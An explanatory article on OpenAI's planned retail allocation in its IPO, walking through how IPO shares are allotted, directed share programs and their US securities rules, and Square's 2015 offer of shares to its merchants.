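# The precedents Sarah Friar cited for OpenAI's retail IPO allocation: Square, Tesla and SpaceX

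## What Friar said in April 2026, and how IPO shares are allotted

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a private company, so its shares do not trade on a stock exchange and most people cannot buy them. That will change if it holds an initial public offering (IPO), in which it first sells shares to the public and they begin trading on an exchange. Funds and other institutions usually get most of the shares in an IPO, while retail investors (individuals who invest their own money) usually get few or none.

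On 8 April 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told CNBC that OpenAI would set aside some of its IPO shares for individuals. She cited three precedents: Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX, and Square, the payments company (now Block) where she had also been chief financial officer. Individuals got shares in these companies in quite different ways, so it matters which one OpenAI means to copy.

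### The interview

Friar said OpenAI would "for sure" reserve some IPO shares for individuals, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI plans retail IPO share allocation, CFO says* (2026), a blog's copy of a news item on MSN. She did not say how many. She also gave no date for the IPO, as Babu (2026) noted in *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors*, a Reuters dispatch of the same day, though she called it "good hygiene" for a company of OpenAI's size to act like a public one. She later told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, then said that the company would not rush, as Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

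Friar said retail investors were appealing partly because AI "needs to garner trust in everything that we do." She also said, "It has to be that everyone partakes," rather than a small group gaining while the rest fall behind. She had made a similar case a week earlier in Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026), where she spoke of access to "the economic upside" of the technology as well as to the technology itself.

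These are separate arguments, and the argument from participation is easier to follow, because a person who owns shares gains if the company prospers. It is less clear why owning shares should make anyone trust an AI system, or why the many people who own none should trust it more because others own some. Friar did not explain the connection.

Her remaining remark was about demand. "Everybody wants to own part of a rocket company," she said, and she hoped people would feel the same about ChatGPT. "It helps when you're a consumer brand." OpenAI had some evidence of such demand, having just raised over $3 billion from individuals in a private sale. Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told Roberts (2026), in *From SpaceX to Jersey Mike’s, companies are finally taking retail investors seriously*, that only firms that sell to consumers are likely to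 treat an IPO as a branding opportunity. A popular brand explains why people might want the shares, but it doesn't show that the shares are worth their price.

Awesome Capital mistakenly called Square's offer to its small-business customers a "direct selling program". It was a directed share program, in which the underwriters reserve part of an IPO, at the company's request, for people the company names or a group it defines.

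Gregory (2026), in *OpenAI Will Reserve Some of Its IPO Shares for Regular Investors*, made the more consequential mistake of writing that Friar had confirmed that OpenAI would hold roughly 30% of its IPO shares for individuals. She had not confirmed this, and the 30% figure was SpaceX's. Babu and Business Today's *OpenAI IPO strategy to include retail investors, says CFO Sarah Friar* (2026) both attribute it to Musk's plans for that company. The slip is understandable because reports of the interview tended to put SpaceX's percentage within a line or two of OpenAI's promise. SpaceX's 30% was itself only a plan, and the final figure was just over 20%.

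### From the prospectus to the first trade

A company that wants to go public hires investment banks as underwriters, which buy the shares at a discount and resell them to investors. In all but the smallest IPOs, several banks share the work as a syndicate. The company then files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its risks and the terms of the sale.

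The SEC's staff check whether the filing discloses what the rules require, and often ask for changes. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*.

Meanwhile the underwriters ask clients for "indications of interest", which state how many shares each would like and at what price, and compile them into an order book. Individuals can take part if their broker has shares to offer. According to Fortune (2026), individuals requested shares in the June 2026 SpaceX IPO through one of five brokers. Charles Schwab required at least $100,000 in the account. Fidelity had lowered its minimum from $500,000 to $2,000, and Robinhood, SoFi and E\*Trade had no minimum. Fidelity's customers could ask for anything from one share to a million, with no guarantee of receiving any. Brokers must also consider whether an IPO suits a customer's income,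 savings and tolerance for risk, and the SEC warns that a firm may refuse to sell to people if it judges the investment unsuitable for them.

The company and the underwriters use the order book to set the offer price, which everyone who buys in the IPO pays. A higher price brings both of them more money, because the banks' fee is typically a percentage of the price. But the banks also have to sell every share and want the clients who buy to be pleased, and a price somewhat below what investors would be willing to pay helps with both. Companies usually publish a price range first and narrow it as orders come in. SpaceX instead offered 555.6 million shares at a fixed price of $135, which raised about $75 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX IPO Retail Allocation*.

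The underwriters then allocate the shares in consultation with the company. In a popular IPO, orders far exceed the supply, so most investors receive fewer shares than they asked for and some receive none.

Then the shares start trading on the exchange, where buyers and sellers set the price. Anyone who was not allotted shares at the offer price has to pay the market price instead. Few shares are for sale at first, because founders, staff and early investors have usually signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, typically 180 days. Underwriters also discourage flipping, the practice of selling IPO shares soon after receiving them. Flipping is legal, but a bank may refuse to give shares in the next IPO to a client who does it. If many people want to buy while so few shares are for sale, the price can climb steeply. It can fall again when the lock-up ends and many shares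 come onto the market at once.

### What an allocation is worth

Suppose a company sells 10 million shares at an offer price of $20. Ana receives an allocation of 50 shares and pays $1,000. Ben also has $1,000 but no allocation, so he waits for the shares to start trading. The first trade is at $26, and Ben buys about 38 shares at that price. The shares close that day at $25.

The first-day return, the percentage change from the offer price to the first day's closing price, is 25%. Ana and Ben each invested $1,000. Ana's shares are now worth $1,250, while Ben's are worth about $962, so he has lost money. Ana gained $250 because she was allotted shares at the offer price, which required no insight into the business. The company would have raised another $50 million if it had been able to sell its 10 million shares at $25.

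SpaceX shares, for example, rose 19% on their first trading day, according to KSL's *Retail investors build big dreams on small slices of SpaceX*. Anyone allotted shares at the $135 offer price had a gain of about $26 a share.

Suppose instead that the shares open at $18 and close at $17, a first-day return of minus 15% from the offer price. Ana's $1,000 is now worth $850. Ben, who bought at $18, has about $944, and a third person who kept her $1,000 in the bank still has all of it. The offer price is a negotiated estimate, and the shares can trade below it. Underwriters sometimes buy shares in the first few days to keep the price from dropping too far below the offer price, but it may fall further once they stop.

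Rationing leaves individuals worse off than these two cases suggest. Suppose Ana orders $1,000 of shares in each IPO. Many people want the one that will rise, so she receives only $100 worth and gains $25. Few people want the one that will fall, so she receives her full $1,000 worth and loses $150. The two IPOs return an average of 5% on the first day, but Ana loses $125. Economists call this the winner's curse, in which buyers receive the most shares in the IPOs that other investors want least.

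A first-day gain also doesn't help a holder who keeps the shares while they decline. *Get your slice* (2025), by the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, lists several companies that set shares aside for individuals in 2025 and compares their share prices on 19 November that year with their offer prices. Circle, which issues a digital currency, was up 147%, and the computing company CoreWeave was up 87%. The ticket seller StubHub was down 49%, and the crypto exchange Gemini was down 57%.

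### Why institutions get most of the shares

The company and its underwriters decide before trading starts what percentage of the shares goes to institutions and what percentage goes to individuals. No rule gives institutions priority, and the SEC treats the split as a business decision that it does not regulate.

Part of the explanation is convenience. According to Bankrate, a personal finance site, selling a million shares to one institution is more efficient than finding 1,000 individuals to take them. This probably matters less now that brokers' apps collect small orders automatically. Individuals ordered more than $100 billion of shares in the SpaceX IPO. But IPO shares still have to be sold through brokers with individual customers, and some members of an underwriting syndicate have none. Several online brokers offer them, but they often have only a small allotment to sell.

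Underwriters also believe, according to the SEC, that institutions and wealthy people are better able to bear the risk and to hold the shares for the long term. Scott Coyle, who runs Click Capital Markets, which supplies IPO shares to retail brokers, disputes the point about holding. He told Roberts that individuals tend to hold on through bad times while institutions' algorithms dump the stock. Coyle's business depends on companies believing this, but Ritter agrees with him. Ritter adds, however, that he knows of no correlation between retail investing and an IPO's success.

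Ritter's explanation is less flattering to the banks. His research indicates that they systematically set offer prices too low and give the underpriced shares to prized clients. Many of those clients do business with the bank partly to get discounted shares that they can resell quickly at a profit. In his view, each share that goes to an individual is one the bank can't use to reward a fund. "From the banks' point of view, they want 100%," he says. The SEC offers some support for this, saying that underwriters usually offer shares in a "hot" IPO to their most valued clients. If Ritter is right, a company that wants individuals in its IPO will generally have to insist on it.

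The figure usually given for individual investors' share of an IPO is 5% to 10%. Babu gave that range in the Reuters report of Friar's interview, and IBTimes UK repeated it when SpaceX listed. Neither article cites a study or dataset, so the Reuters report is the best source for the figure.

The available figures are lower. Renaissance Capital found that most companies that announced a retail portion in 2025 set it at around 1% to 5%. Gemini, at 30%, was a rare exception. Only 10% of that year's IPOs of $50 million or more formally disclosed a retail portion, up from 3% the year before. Steve Quirk, Robinhood's chief brokerage officer, recalls that in the early days his firm had to "scratch, kick, and beg just to get a 1% allocation".

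The 5% to 10% range may still be right, because these numbers may measure something else. Renaissance Capital points out that a prospectus need not mention shares that reach individuals through Fidelity and similar platforms, so the disclosed portions understate the total. The retail portion also depends on whether "retail" includes the big banks' wealthy private clients, whom the SEC's bulletin groups with institutions as the usual recipients. The range is best read as an industry rule of thumb. How generous a promise looks depends partly on which figure it is compared with. Babu called SpaceX's planned 30% at least three times the usual share of an offering, but it was at least six times the portions that most companies disclosed in 2025.

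### Three ways to become a shareholder

Friar's examples run together three ways in which an individual can come to own shares in a newly public company.

In a directed share program, the company chooses who can buy shares at the offer price. Robinhood began handling such programs in 2021, and Fortune (2021) described those eligible as employees, customers, vendors and others with ties to the company. Being a customer of the broker is not enough to qualify. Square arranged a program of this kind for merchants who used its payment services.

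In a retail allocation, the company and its underwriters decide how much of the IPO goes to the general public, and brokers pass the shares on to their customers. The buyers again pay the offer price, but they need no connection to the company. They need an account at a participating broker with enough money in it to meet any minimum, and whether they get shares also depends partly on luck. SpaceX sold shares this way.

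The SEC says individuals more commonly buy shares on the exchange in the days after an IPO. The buyer pays the market price, as Ben did, and the money goes to the seller rather than the company, which has no say in who buys. A company can therefore gain many individual shareholders over the years without reserving any shares for them, and most of Tesla's individual shareholders bought this way.

Friar's promise to reserve some shares "for retail" could mean a program for ChatGPT's customers, an allocation open to anyone with a suitable brokerage account, or a mix of the two. It cannot mean buying shares on the exchange, as happened with Tesla, because that only requires OpenAI to go public.

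## How a directed share program works

In a directed share program, a company chooses some of the buyers in its IPO. They pay the same offer price as the other IPO buyers, and the underwriters earn their usual fee on the shares, according to FindLaw's *Securities Registration*, a guide for lawyers that describes programs from the dot-com boom.

Companies offer directed shares, also called "friends and family" shares, to their directors, officers, employees and affiliates, and also to suppliers and business partners. A few, like Square, have invited customers. Renaissance Capital's *IPO University* defines the program too narrowly, leaving out suppliers, business partners and customers.

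In *Issuer-Directed Shares and Related FINRA Issues* (2017), the corporate lawyers Nordtvedt and King put the usual maximum at 5% of the offering. This limit is customary, and companies have gone well beyond it. Internet Capital Group, a dot-com company, had its underwriters reserve almost 30% of its IPO for business associates. These percentages are of the shares on sale, not of the whole company, a distinction Quartz missed in its report on SpaceX's program. If a company sells 10% of its shares in the IPO, a 5% program covers 0.5% of its shares.

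A directed share program is one of several ways to sell shares to people outside the big funds, and it can include different people than a retail allocation does. Someone with a large account at the right broker may get shares in a retail allocation but not qualify for a directed program, while a café owner who has never bought a share may qualify only for the directed program.

Employees who take part in a directed share program pay the full offer price with their own money, and can lose it. An employee share plan, by contrast, is part of staff pay. Employees usually receive shares or options free or at a discount, often on condition that they stay for some years.

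A private sale takes place outside the registered offering. OpenAI's $3 billion sale to individuals was a private sale before any IPO, so the buyers got shares they could not resell on an exchange. A company can also hold a private sale at the same time as its IPO, which Nordtvedt and King call a concurrent private placement. Like a directed share program, this lets the company choose its buyers, but the shares are sold under an exemption from registration.

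### From the invitation list to the allotment

The company first asks its underwriters to reserve a percentage of the shares, which it discloses in the prospectus. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX lists "up to five percent" for certain employees and people whom its executives identified. It does not promise to allocate the full five percent. Square named its "existing sellers" as the group it would invite in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2015), but left the percentage blank for a later version.

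The company then draws up a list of people to invite. In the dot-com years, senior executives wrote this list themselves, and it might include 500 names or more. Choosing individually is impractical with a large number of customers, so a company that wants to include them needs a rule, such as inviting everyone who opened an account before a certain date.

One firm then administers the program, which may be the lead underwriter or a broker with an online system for running it. Fidelity advertises that a company only has to supply names and email addresses and that Fidelity's staff will handle the rest, including messages to participants and dealings with lawyers and underwriters.

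Invitations go out once the company has a preliminary prospectus, the version it circulates before the price is set. According to E\*TRADE's *Directed Share Program*, the invited person follows a link in an email, applies for an account, states the maximum number of shares they might want and deposits enough money to cover them. Participants at Robinhood must also review the prospectus and confirm that FINRA's rules allow them to buy, according to Robinhood's *What’s a directed share program?* None of these steps commits them to buying shares. After the company and the underwriters set the price, the E\*TRADE customer enters the number of shares they actually want to buy.

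FindLaw advises companies to be very clear that they have not agreed in advance to any number of shares, because participants often receive fewer than they ask for. The company must not allot anyone more shares than they said they would buy.

If people on the list don't buy all the reserved shares, the underwriters sell the rest to other investors. SpaceX planned to sell any leftover shares to the "general public", according to Reuters' *SpaceX sets aside 5% of IPO shares for selected buyers, waives lock-up* (2026). The phrase is a little misleading because it means the underwriters' other customers, who in most IPOs are mainly institutions.

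### One program with too many orders, and with too few

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which sells 10 million shares at $20, reserves 5% of them, or 500,000 shares, for its customers. It invites 20,000 people, and each may ask for up to 100 shares.

Orders come in from 12,500 customers, who ask for 100 shares each. The reserve covers 40% of the 1.25 million shares they request. If the company fills every order in the same proportion, each customer gets 40 shares and pays $800. The shares close at $25 on the first day, so each customer has gained $200.

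Together the customers have gained $2.5 million, at no extra cost to the company. Without the program, it would have sold those 500,000 shares at $20 to the underwriters' clients, who would have made the gain instead.

The company could draw lots instead. Then 5,000 customers would get their full 100 shares and gain $500 each, while 7,500 would get nothing. The total gain would be the same, but far more customers would have reason to complain.

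Now suppose the IPO is unpopular and only 1,500 customers ask for 100 shares each. They want 150,000 shares in all, so everyone gets the full 100 and pays $2,000. The underwriters sell the other 350,000 to their own clients at $20. The shares close at $17, and each customer has lost $300.

A customer who bought in both IPOs would have gained $200 on one and lost $300 on the other, although the two rose by an average of 5%. This is the winner's curse again. The reserve makes it milder but doesn't remove it, because a customer who can count on 40% of an order in a popular IPO still does better than one who gets a tenth of it or nothing.

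The example also depends on how many people the company invites. If it had a million customers and all of them wanted shares, the reserve would come to half a share each, worth $10.

### Why an invitation is an offer

Under US law, an email telling customers that they can buy shares is an offer of securities, and the Securities Act of 1933 restricts when and how a company can make one.

The restrictions come from Section 5 of the Act (full text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site). Before a company files its registration statement, it may not offer its shares to the public, even in conversation. Between the filing and the day the registration takes effect, it may make offers, but any written offer must meet the legal requirements for a prospectus. It may not complete a sale until the registration takes effect.

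The legal problem for a directed share program arises in the middle period, when the invitations go out. The Act defines a prospectus to include any letter, notice or advertisement that offers a security for sale. An email with the words "you can buy up to 100 shares" is therefore a prospectus, and an unlawful one, because it omits almost everything a prospectus must contain. Attaching the proper document does not by itself make the email lawful, so the company needs an exception.

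It finds one in Rule 134, the current text of which is on eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. The rule lets a company send a brief notice of basic facts about the IPO. The notice may describe how to open an account and register interest, and the rule specifically mentions "directed share plans". To go further and ask people whether they want shares, the company must meet two more conditions:

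- The preliminary prospectus must come with the message or before it, including a price range where the rules require one. A working link to the prospectus is enough.
- The message must state that nobody can accept an offer to buy, or take any of the purchase price, until the registration takes effect. It must add that the recipient can withdraw without obligation until someone accepts the offer after that date.

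Rule 134 used to be harder to work with. During the dot-com boom, according to FindLaw, the SEC questioned companies closely about their emails to potential participants. It rebuked one company and its underwriter over an email whose attachments complied with the rule but whose main text lacked the required statement. FindLaw advised companies to invite people in meetings or by telephone and to keep links out of emails. The advice about links is out of date because the present version of the rule dates from 2005, with later amendments, but the ban on improper written offers still applies.

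If the company adds a paragraph on why its shares are a good investment, the message no longer qualifies as a Rule 134 notice. It may still be lawful as a free writing prospectus, a written offer outside the formal prospectus, which US rules allow on conditions that can include filing it with the SEC. At present, only large, established public companies can send one to people who have not received the formal prospectus, according to King & Spalding's *Key Regulatory Considerations for IPOs* (2026). In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting more companies do this, but only if they already report publicly, so the change would do little for a company inviting customers to its IPO.

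A company is even more constrained before it files. Under Rule 135, it can publish a short notice of a planned IPO, including whether it is directing the offering to a particular class of buyers, but it must not name the underwriters. An executive in Friar's position can therefore give few details of a program at that point, even if she has one in mind.

### Why nobody may pay early

The ban on taking money follows from the ban on selling, because a customer who has paid for shares has effectively bought them. Before the registration takes effect, the price is not final and the SEC's staff may still require changes to the prospectus, so the customer must be free to read the final terms and decide not to buy.

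This seems to conflict with E\*TRADE's request that people fund their accounts before the price is set. According to FindLaw, money in a person's own brokerage account isn't yet a payment for shares, as long as the person can withdraw it or spend it on something else and nothing in the arrangement binds them to buy. FindLaw still thought it safer not to require the money early.

Someone who buys shares after an unlawful offer has a year to demand their money back. In the dot-com years, Hambrecht & Quist, an underwriter for Engage Technologies, gave written materials to about 80 Engage employees who could buy up to 300,000 shares between them. Engage had to warn investors in its prospectus that the materials might have been unlawful. If the employees bought all the shares at $15 each and the shares became worthless, Engage could owe them about $4.5 million plus interest.

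For that year, the refund right lets buyers keep their shares if the price rises and return them if it falls, so the company pays for the mistake when its shares are doing badly. Engage's mistake involved 80 people, but a faulty email to every customer could give the same right to everyone who bought.

### Brokers, fund managers and favours to executives

Two more rules come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. They exist because IPO shares can be worth more than they cost, which makes them useful as gifts.

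Rule 5130 stops people in the securities business from keeping such shares for themselves. Under FINRA's *5130. Restrictions on the Purchase and Sale of Initial Equity Public Offerings*, a broker may not sell IPO shares to an account in which a "restricted person" has an interest, with some exceptions. Restricted persons include:

- brokerage firms, their staff and many of their owners
- lawyers, accountants and others who advise the lead underwriter on the IPO
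- people who manage investments for banks, funds and insurers
- some close relatives of all these, such as those who depend on them for more than a quarter of their income

Before selling to anyone, the broker must have obtained a statement within the past 12 months that the account is eligible, which is why Robinhood includes the question on its form.

The rule is looser for directed shares. A restricted person can often buy them if the company names that person in writing. Fund managers qualify under the current text, although Nordtvedt and King list portfolio managers among those who still can't buy. Brokerage staff and the underwriter's advisers remain excluded unless they or a close relative work for the company or sit on its board.

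Large programs have their own exception. For example, a stockbroker who sells jam at a weekend market and takes payments through an app can't buy shares if the app's owner offers them only to a list of 500 favoured merchants, but he can if it offers them to at least 10,000 people and meets three other conditions. Everyone must have the chance to buy an equivalent number of shares or receive a number set by a uniform formula. If there aren't enough shares for everyone, the company must choose who gets them at random or by another method that leaves no room for discretion. The group also must not contain a disproportionate number of restricted persons. The invented program for 20,000 customers would qualify whether the company cut every order to 40% or drew lots.

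FINRA's *5131. New Issue Allocations and Distributions* prohibits "spinning", in which a bank gives IPO shares to another company's executives to win or reward that company's business. A bank may not allot shares to an executive officer or director of a company that has been its investment banking client in the past 12 months. It also may not do so if it expects to win the company's investment banking business in the next three months, or on condition that the company gives it such business. The ban covers public companies and larger private ones.

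Rule 5131 also has an exception for directed shares, provided the company gives its instructions in writing and the bank has no influence over whom it picks. The exception makes sense if the only worry is that banks will use cheap shares to win business, but the rule does not stop the company from doing the same. For example, a software firm could direct shares to the executive who decides which software a large customer buys.

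FINRA (2026) has proposed exempting certain collective trust funds, a type of pooled investment, from both rules. In July the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve the change, which would not affect the treatment of directed shares.

### Lock-ups, and why some programs do without them

Some lock-ups end in stages instead of all at once after the usual 180 days. SpaceX planned to let holders sell up to 20% of their restricted shares soon after its second-quarter results and more in later batches, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Staging spreads out the selling but doesn't reduce the number of shares holders can eventually sell.

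Institutions that buy in the IPO normally sign no lock-up and can sell immediately. Sources disagree about whether people who buy directed shares face one. FindLaw describes the shares as generally free of any lock-up. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Reserves Up to 5% of IPO Stock for Staff and Friends* (2026) reports that participants often face one, and presents SpaceX's decision to waive it as a departure from usual practice. The simplest explanation is that lock-ups have become more common since the dot-com boom, though neither source counts the programs that impose them.

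If a company's officers and directors have agreed to a lock-up, Rule 5131 requires that the lock-up also cover any directed shares they buy. The company can choose whether to restrict directed shares bought by anyone else.

One argument for a lock-up is that a company that reserves shares to build long-term ties gains little if the buyers sell them the same afternoon. A lock-up also keeps more shares off the market in the first months.

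One argument against a lock-up is that a small program hardly affects the supply of shares. According to FindLaw, if participants in a 5% program sell immediately, their shares go to the kind of investors who would have bought them without the program. A lock-up is also hard to defend to customers. In the hypothetical IPO that fell to $17, a fund could have sold on the first morning at $18, while a customer with 100 locked-up shares would have had to wait six months to sell.

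Without a lock-up, a company has to rely on brokers to discourage flipping, which FINRA defines as selling within 30 days of the offering. Brokers' limits on flipping can be stricter for individuals than for funds, as they were in the SpaceX IPO, according to The Business Times' *Retail investors face tighter limits than funds in SpaceX IPO flipping* (2026). But the threat of being excluded from future IPOs deters only people who want to take part in them, so a merchant who opened a brokerage account to buy shares in one company has little to lose by flipping.

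### What the company gains and what can go wrong

Companies use these programs to give people they depend on a stake in their success. Robinhood describes them as a way to recognise "friends of the company". In the example, the company's customers gained $2.5 million that would otherwise have gone to investors it had never met. The company also got a reason to write to 20,000 customers about its IPO, and perhaps some press coverage.

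A subtler benefit of a directed share program is that the company knows whom it invited to buy shares. Under Rule 5131, the lead underwriter has to tell the company which institutions bought shares and how many, but need only give a total for retail investors.

It is unclear whether a directed share program makes customers more loyal. A person who holds 40 shares might buy more from the company as a result, or might have wanted the shares because they were already a devoted customer.

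Nordtvedt and King warn that a directed share program adds cost, complexity and risk, and that demand may not justify them. An administrator such as Fidelity can take over much of the work, but the company remains liable for an unlawful offer. In the dot-com years, some companies abandoned their programs after the SEC began asking questions, though FindLaw notes that abandoning a program would not, in theory, wholly undo an offer already made.

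A directed share program may also alienate customers. Nordtvedt and King mention "negative implications" if the IPO disappoints. A fund that loses 15% on the first day has made one bad trade among many, but a shopkeeper who loses $300 may feel that the firm that handles her payments advised her to invest, and she can take her business elsewhere. Even a successful IPO can disappoint customers, such as the 7,500 people in the example who entered the draw and got nothing.

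### Friends' shares and the offer price

The program also creates a conflict of interest, because an executive who can direct shares to friends has a reason to accept a low offer price. If the price is $20 instead of $25, the people on the list in the example gain $2.5 million, while the company raises $50 million less. An executive who owns 1% of the company bears very roughly $500,000 of that cost, while one who owns almost no stock bears almost none of it and still gets their friends' gratitude.

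Economists took an interest in such incentives after the high first-day returns of the dot-com boom. In *Why Has IPO Underpricing Changed Over Time?* (2004), Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter put the average first-day return at 7% in the 1980s, almost 15% from 1990 to 1998, and 65% in 1999 and 2000.

Alexander Ljungqvist and William Wilhelm offered one explanation in *IPO Pricing in the Dot-com Bubble* (2003). They compared IPOs from before and during the boom, using statistical controls to separate the effect of the period from that of the companies going public. Ownership before the IPO had changed and insiders were selling fewer of their own shares, so the people negotiating the price had less to lose if it was too low. Their explanation also included larger and more frequent friends-and-family allocations. After they accounted for the changes in ownership and insider selling, little about 1999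 and 2000 looked unusual except the number of young technology firms.

Loughran and Ritter put more weight on the banks' role. They argue that companies had come to care more about favourable coverage from the banks' analysts than about the offer price. Banks were also allocating shares in other hot IPOs to executives' personal accounts, a practice known as spinning, which FINRA banned in 2011.

Neither study shows that directed share programs cause low offer prices. The programs were not randomly assigned to companies, and an expected jump in the share price could itself lead to larger programs. When people expect IPO shares to soar, more friends and suppliers ask for them, and companies reserve more. FindLaw remarked at the time on the interest these programs attracted in a hot market.

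The argument is weaker still for a program open to thousands of customers under a fixed rule, because executives can't use it to hand out personal favours. The company might still want a low price so that its customers profit, but this would be a very expensive way to please them. Everyone in the IPO pays the same price, so in the example each dollar off costs the company $10 million, of which its customers receive at most $500,000.

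## Square's offer to its merchants in 2015

Square ran an open program like this when it went public in November 2015, with Friar as its chief financial officer. Jack Dorsey and Jim McKelvey had founded the company in 2009 to let anyone with a phone take card payments. In the year to mid-2015, over two million merchants, whom Square calls sellers, each accepted five or more payments with it. The company was still losing money, with a loss of $77.6 million in the first half of 2015.

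Square centered its IPO pitch on these merchants, and offering them shares suited that pitch. The opening pages of its prospectus feature a pie maker from New Jersey and the owners of a business called Lavender & Honey. On listing day, a San Francisco florist rang the opening bell by processing a sale to Dorsey's mother, according to Square's *Meet Cheri Mims of Lilybelle Flowers* (2015).

### The terms

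Square's October prospectus reserved shares only for its existing merchants. In an amended version of 6 November, Square added customers of Square Cash, its service for sending money to other people. It also capped the reserve at 5% of the IPO, excluding any extra shares the underwriters could buy under their over-allotment option. Renaissance Capital's *Jack Dorsey's Square sets terms for $324 million IPO* (2015) mentions only the Square Cash customers, not the merchants the program was originally for.

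Buyers paid the offer price and no fees. They ordered in dollar amounts of at least $100 and could receive fractions of a share. Each account could make one purchase, and enrolment was first come, first served. This method is simpler than drawing lots or cutting every order in proportion, but it favours people who read their email promptly, which merchants busy serving customers may not do.

Square's directors and executive officers could not take part. The buyers had no lock-up, so they could sell on the first day of trading.

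Merchants had less control than funds over the price at which they sold. LOYAL3, the online broker that ran the program and was also an underwriter of the IPO, combined its customers' sales into a batch, typically once a day. Merchants received the batch's price and couldn't choose a moment to sell as the price moved during the day, as funds could. On the first day of trading, Square's shares opened at $11.20 and rose as high as $14.28 (Rao, 2015, *Square Closes At $13.07 Per Share, Up 45% From IPO Price*).

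### The email of 9 November

Nine days before it set the offer price, Square emailed people an invitation to buy shares. Square's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2015) contains the full text of the email. The subject line was "Own a part of Square", and the greeting was "To our sellers", although the email also went to Square Cash customers. It said that Square stood "for inclusion" and that LOYAL3 let ordinary people buy at the same price and time as institutions. Each email included a unique code that could be used for one purchase.

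The message went well beyond the brief notice that Rule 134 allows, and Square filed it with the SEC as a free writing prospectus. It was lawful only if the preliminary prospectus came with it. Square therefore told recipients near the end of the email that they could forward it to another address of their own, but only by email and unchanged, so that the link to the prospectus would still work.

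LOYAL3 also posted a video, and Square (2015) filed the transcript. In the video, Dorsey says Square wants to share its IPO with sellers "in the spirit of leveling the playing field". The video and the email contain almost no information about the risks, and neither mentions that Square was losing money. Both tell people to read the prospectus before investing.

### Who received the money

The Start Small Foundation sold the reserved shares, so Square received none of the money. Dorsey had created the foundation, a charitable fund, to support artists, musicians and local businesses. It is a donor-advised fund, meaning that a public charity (here the Silicon Valley Community Foundation) holds the money and the donor recommends how to spend it.

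On 18 November Square (2015) announced an offer price of $9 for 27 million shares. The foundation was selling 1.35 million of them, or 5%, for $12.15 million before the underwriters' discount. At the close of the IPO, Square (2015) reported that the underwriters had bought another 4.05 million shares from the company under their over-allotment option. The foundation sold no more, so its portion fell to 4.3% of the total.

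The email correctly told merchants that the proceeds would support the foundation selling the shares, but their orders did not raise any extra money for it. The underwriters had committed to buy every share in the IPO if they bought any, and would have sold any shares the merchants didn't buy to other investors at the same price.

Dorsey's foundation also bore the cost of the low price, which the company bears in most programs. It would have raised $16.2 million at $12 a share, the midpoint of Square's published range. The shares it sold for $12.15 million were worth about $17.6 million by the end of the first day of trading.

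A year later, Dorsey arranged to sell up to about 7% of his Square shares, partly to continue funding the foundation, according to Square's *Statement on Executive Trading Plan* (2016).

### How many merchants bought

Over 14,000 sellers bought shares, according to Square's *Q4 2015 Shareholder Letter* (March 2016). If they bought all 1.35 million shares, they spent an average of about $870 each.

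The true average may be lower. The sellers may have spent less than $12.15 million in total, because Square Cash customers could buy from the same reserve and the underwriters would have sold any leftover shares to the public. The figure of "over 14,000" is also a minimum, so the money may have been spread across more people.

Some spent much more than the average. Trusted Insight (2015) carried a report on Tushar and Leena Bajaj, a couple who had casually traded stocks for years but had never been able to buy in an IPO. They invested about $2,500 and had gained about $1,000 after 28 days. Part of the case for such programs is that they reach people who don't already own shares, so it would be useful to know how many of the 14,000 were experienced investors like the Bajajs.

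Square had over two million active sellers, so about 0.7% of them bought shares. The true figure is almost certainly below 1%, because 1% would be at least 20,000 buyers, and a company with that many would hardly report "over 14,000". The offer was open only to US residents, which excluded Square's sellers in Canada and Japan, but the company earned nearly all its revenue in the United States, so leaving those sellers out of the calculation should change the percentage little.

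Of Square's merchants, 99% bought no shares, which could reflect a lack of interest, a lack of shares, or both. The reserve came to about $6 for each active seller. If each buyer had bought only the $100 minimum, there would have been enough for 121,500 people, or about 6% of the sellers. Square's letter doesn't say how many people tried to buy or whether LOYAL3 turned anyone away.

The buyers also gained little say in the company. The reserved shares made up roughly 0.4% of Square's stock after the IPO. They carried one vote each, while existing holders' shares carried ten, so the program accounted for less than 0.05% of the votes.

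### What a $500 purchase was worth

Square's published range of $11 to $13 was already below the $15.46 a share that private investors had paid, according to PYMNTS's *Square Circles Its (Rollicking) One-Year Anniversary*. At $9, the company was worth about $3.2 billion, down from $6 billion in its last private round, which had closed a month earlier, according to *Square IPO Summary*, a note from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Some investors from that round received extra shares at the time of the IPO, which Square recorded as a $32 million dividend. The merchants had no such protection, but because they had ordered in dollars, they got a third more shares at $9 than they would have at $12.

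An offer price below the range usually means that institutions were unwilling to pay what the company had hoped for. Shares in such IPOs rose by an average of 3% on their first day between 1980 and 2013, according to Ritter's figures in Quartz's *Square’s IPO achieved something that hasn’t been seen in 17 years*. Square's rose by 45%. The last comparable jump after a price cut had been in November 1998, when shares in TheGlobe.com, an early social network, rose 606% in a day. Square's low price had suggested a winner's curse, so the merchants were lucky that the shares rose.

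A $500 order bought 55.56 shares. The table shows their value on later dates. The prices come from Rao's report on the first day of trading, Rao's *Square Falls Below Its IPO Price* (2016), PYMNTS, The Next Web (2020) and Macrotrends' *Block* (2024).

| Date | Share price | Value of $500 invested at $9 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2015 (first day's close) | $13.07 | $726 | Rao |
| 20 January 2016 (low in early trading) | $8.75 | $486 | Rao |
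| November 2016 (one year) | $12.16 | $676 | PYMNTS |
| 23 November 2020 (five years; day's high) | $208 | $11,556 | The Next Web |
| 5 August 2021 (record close) | $281.81 | $15,656 | Macrotrends |
| 22 November 2024 (nine years) | $92.26 | $5,126 | Macrotrends |

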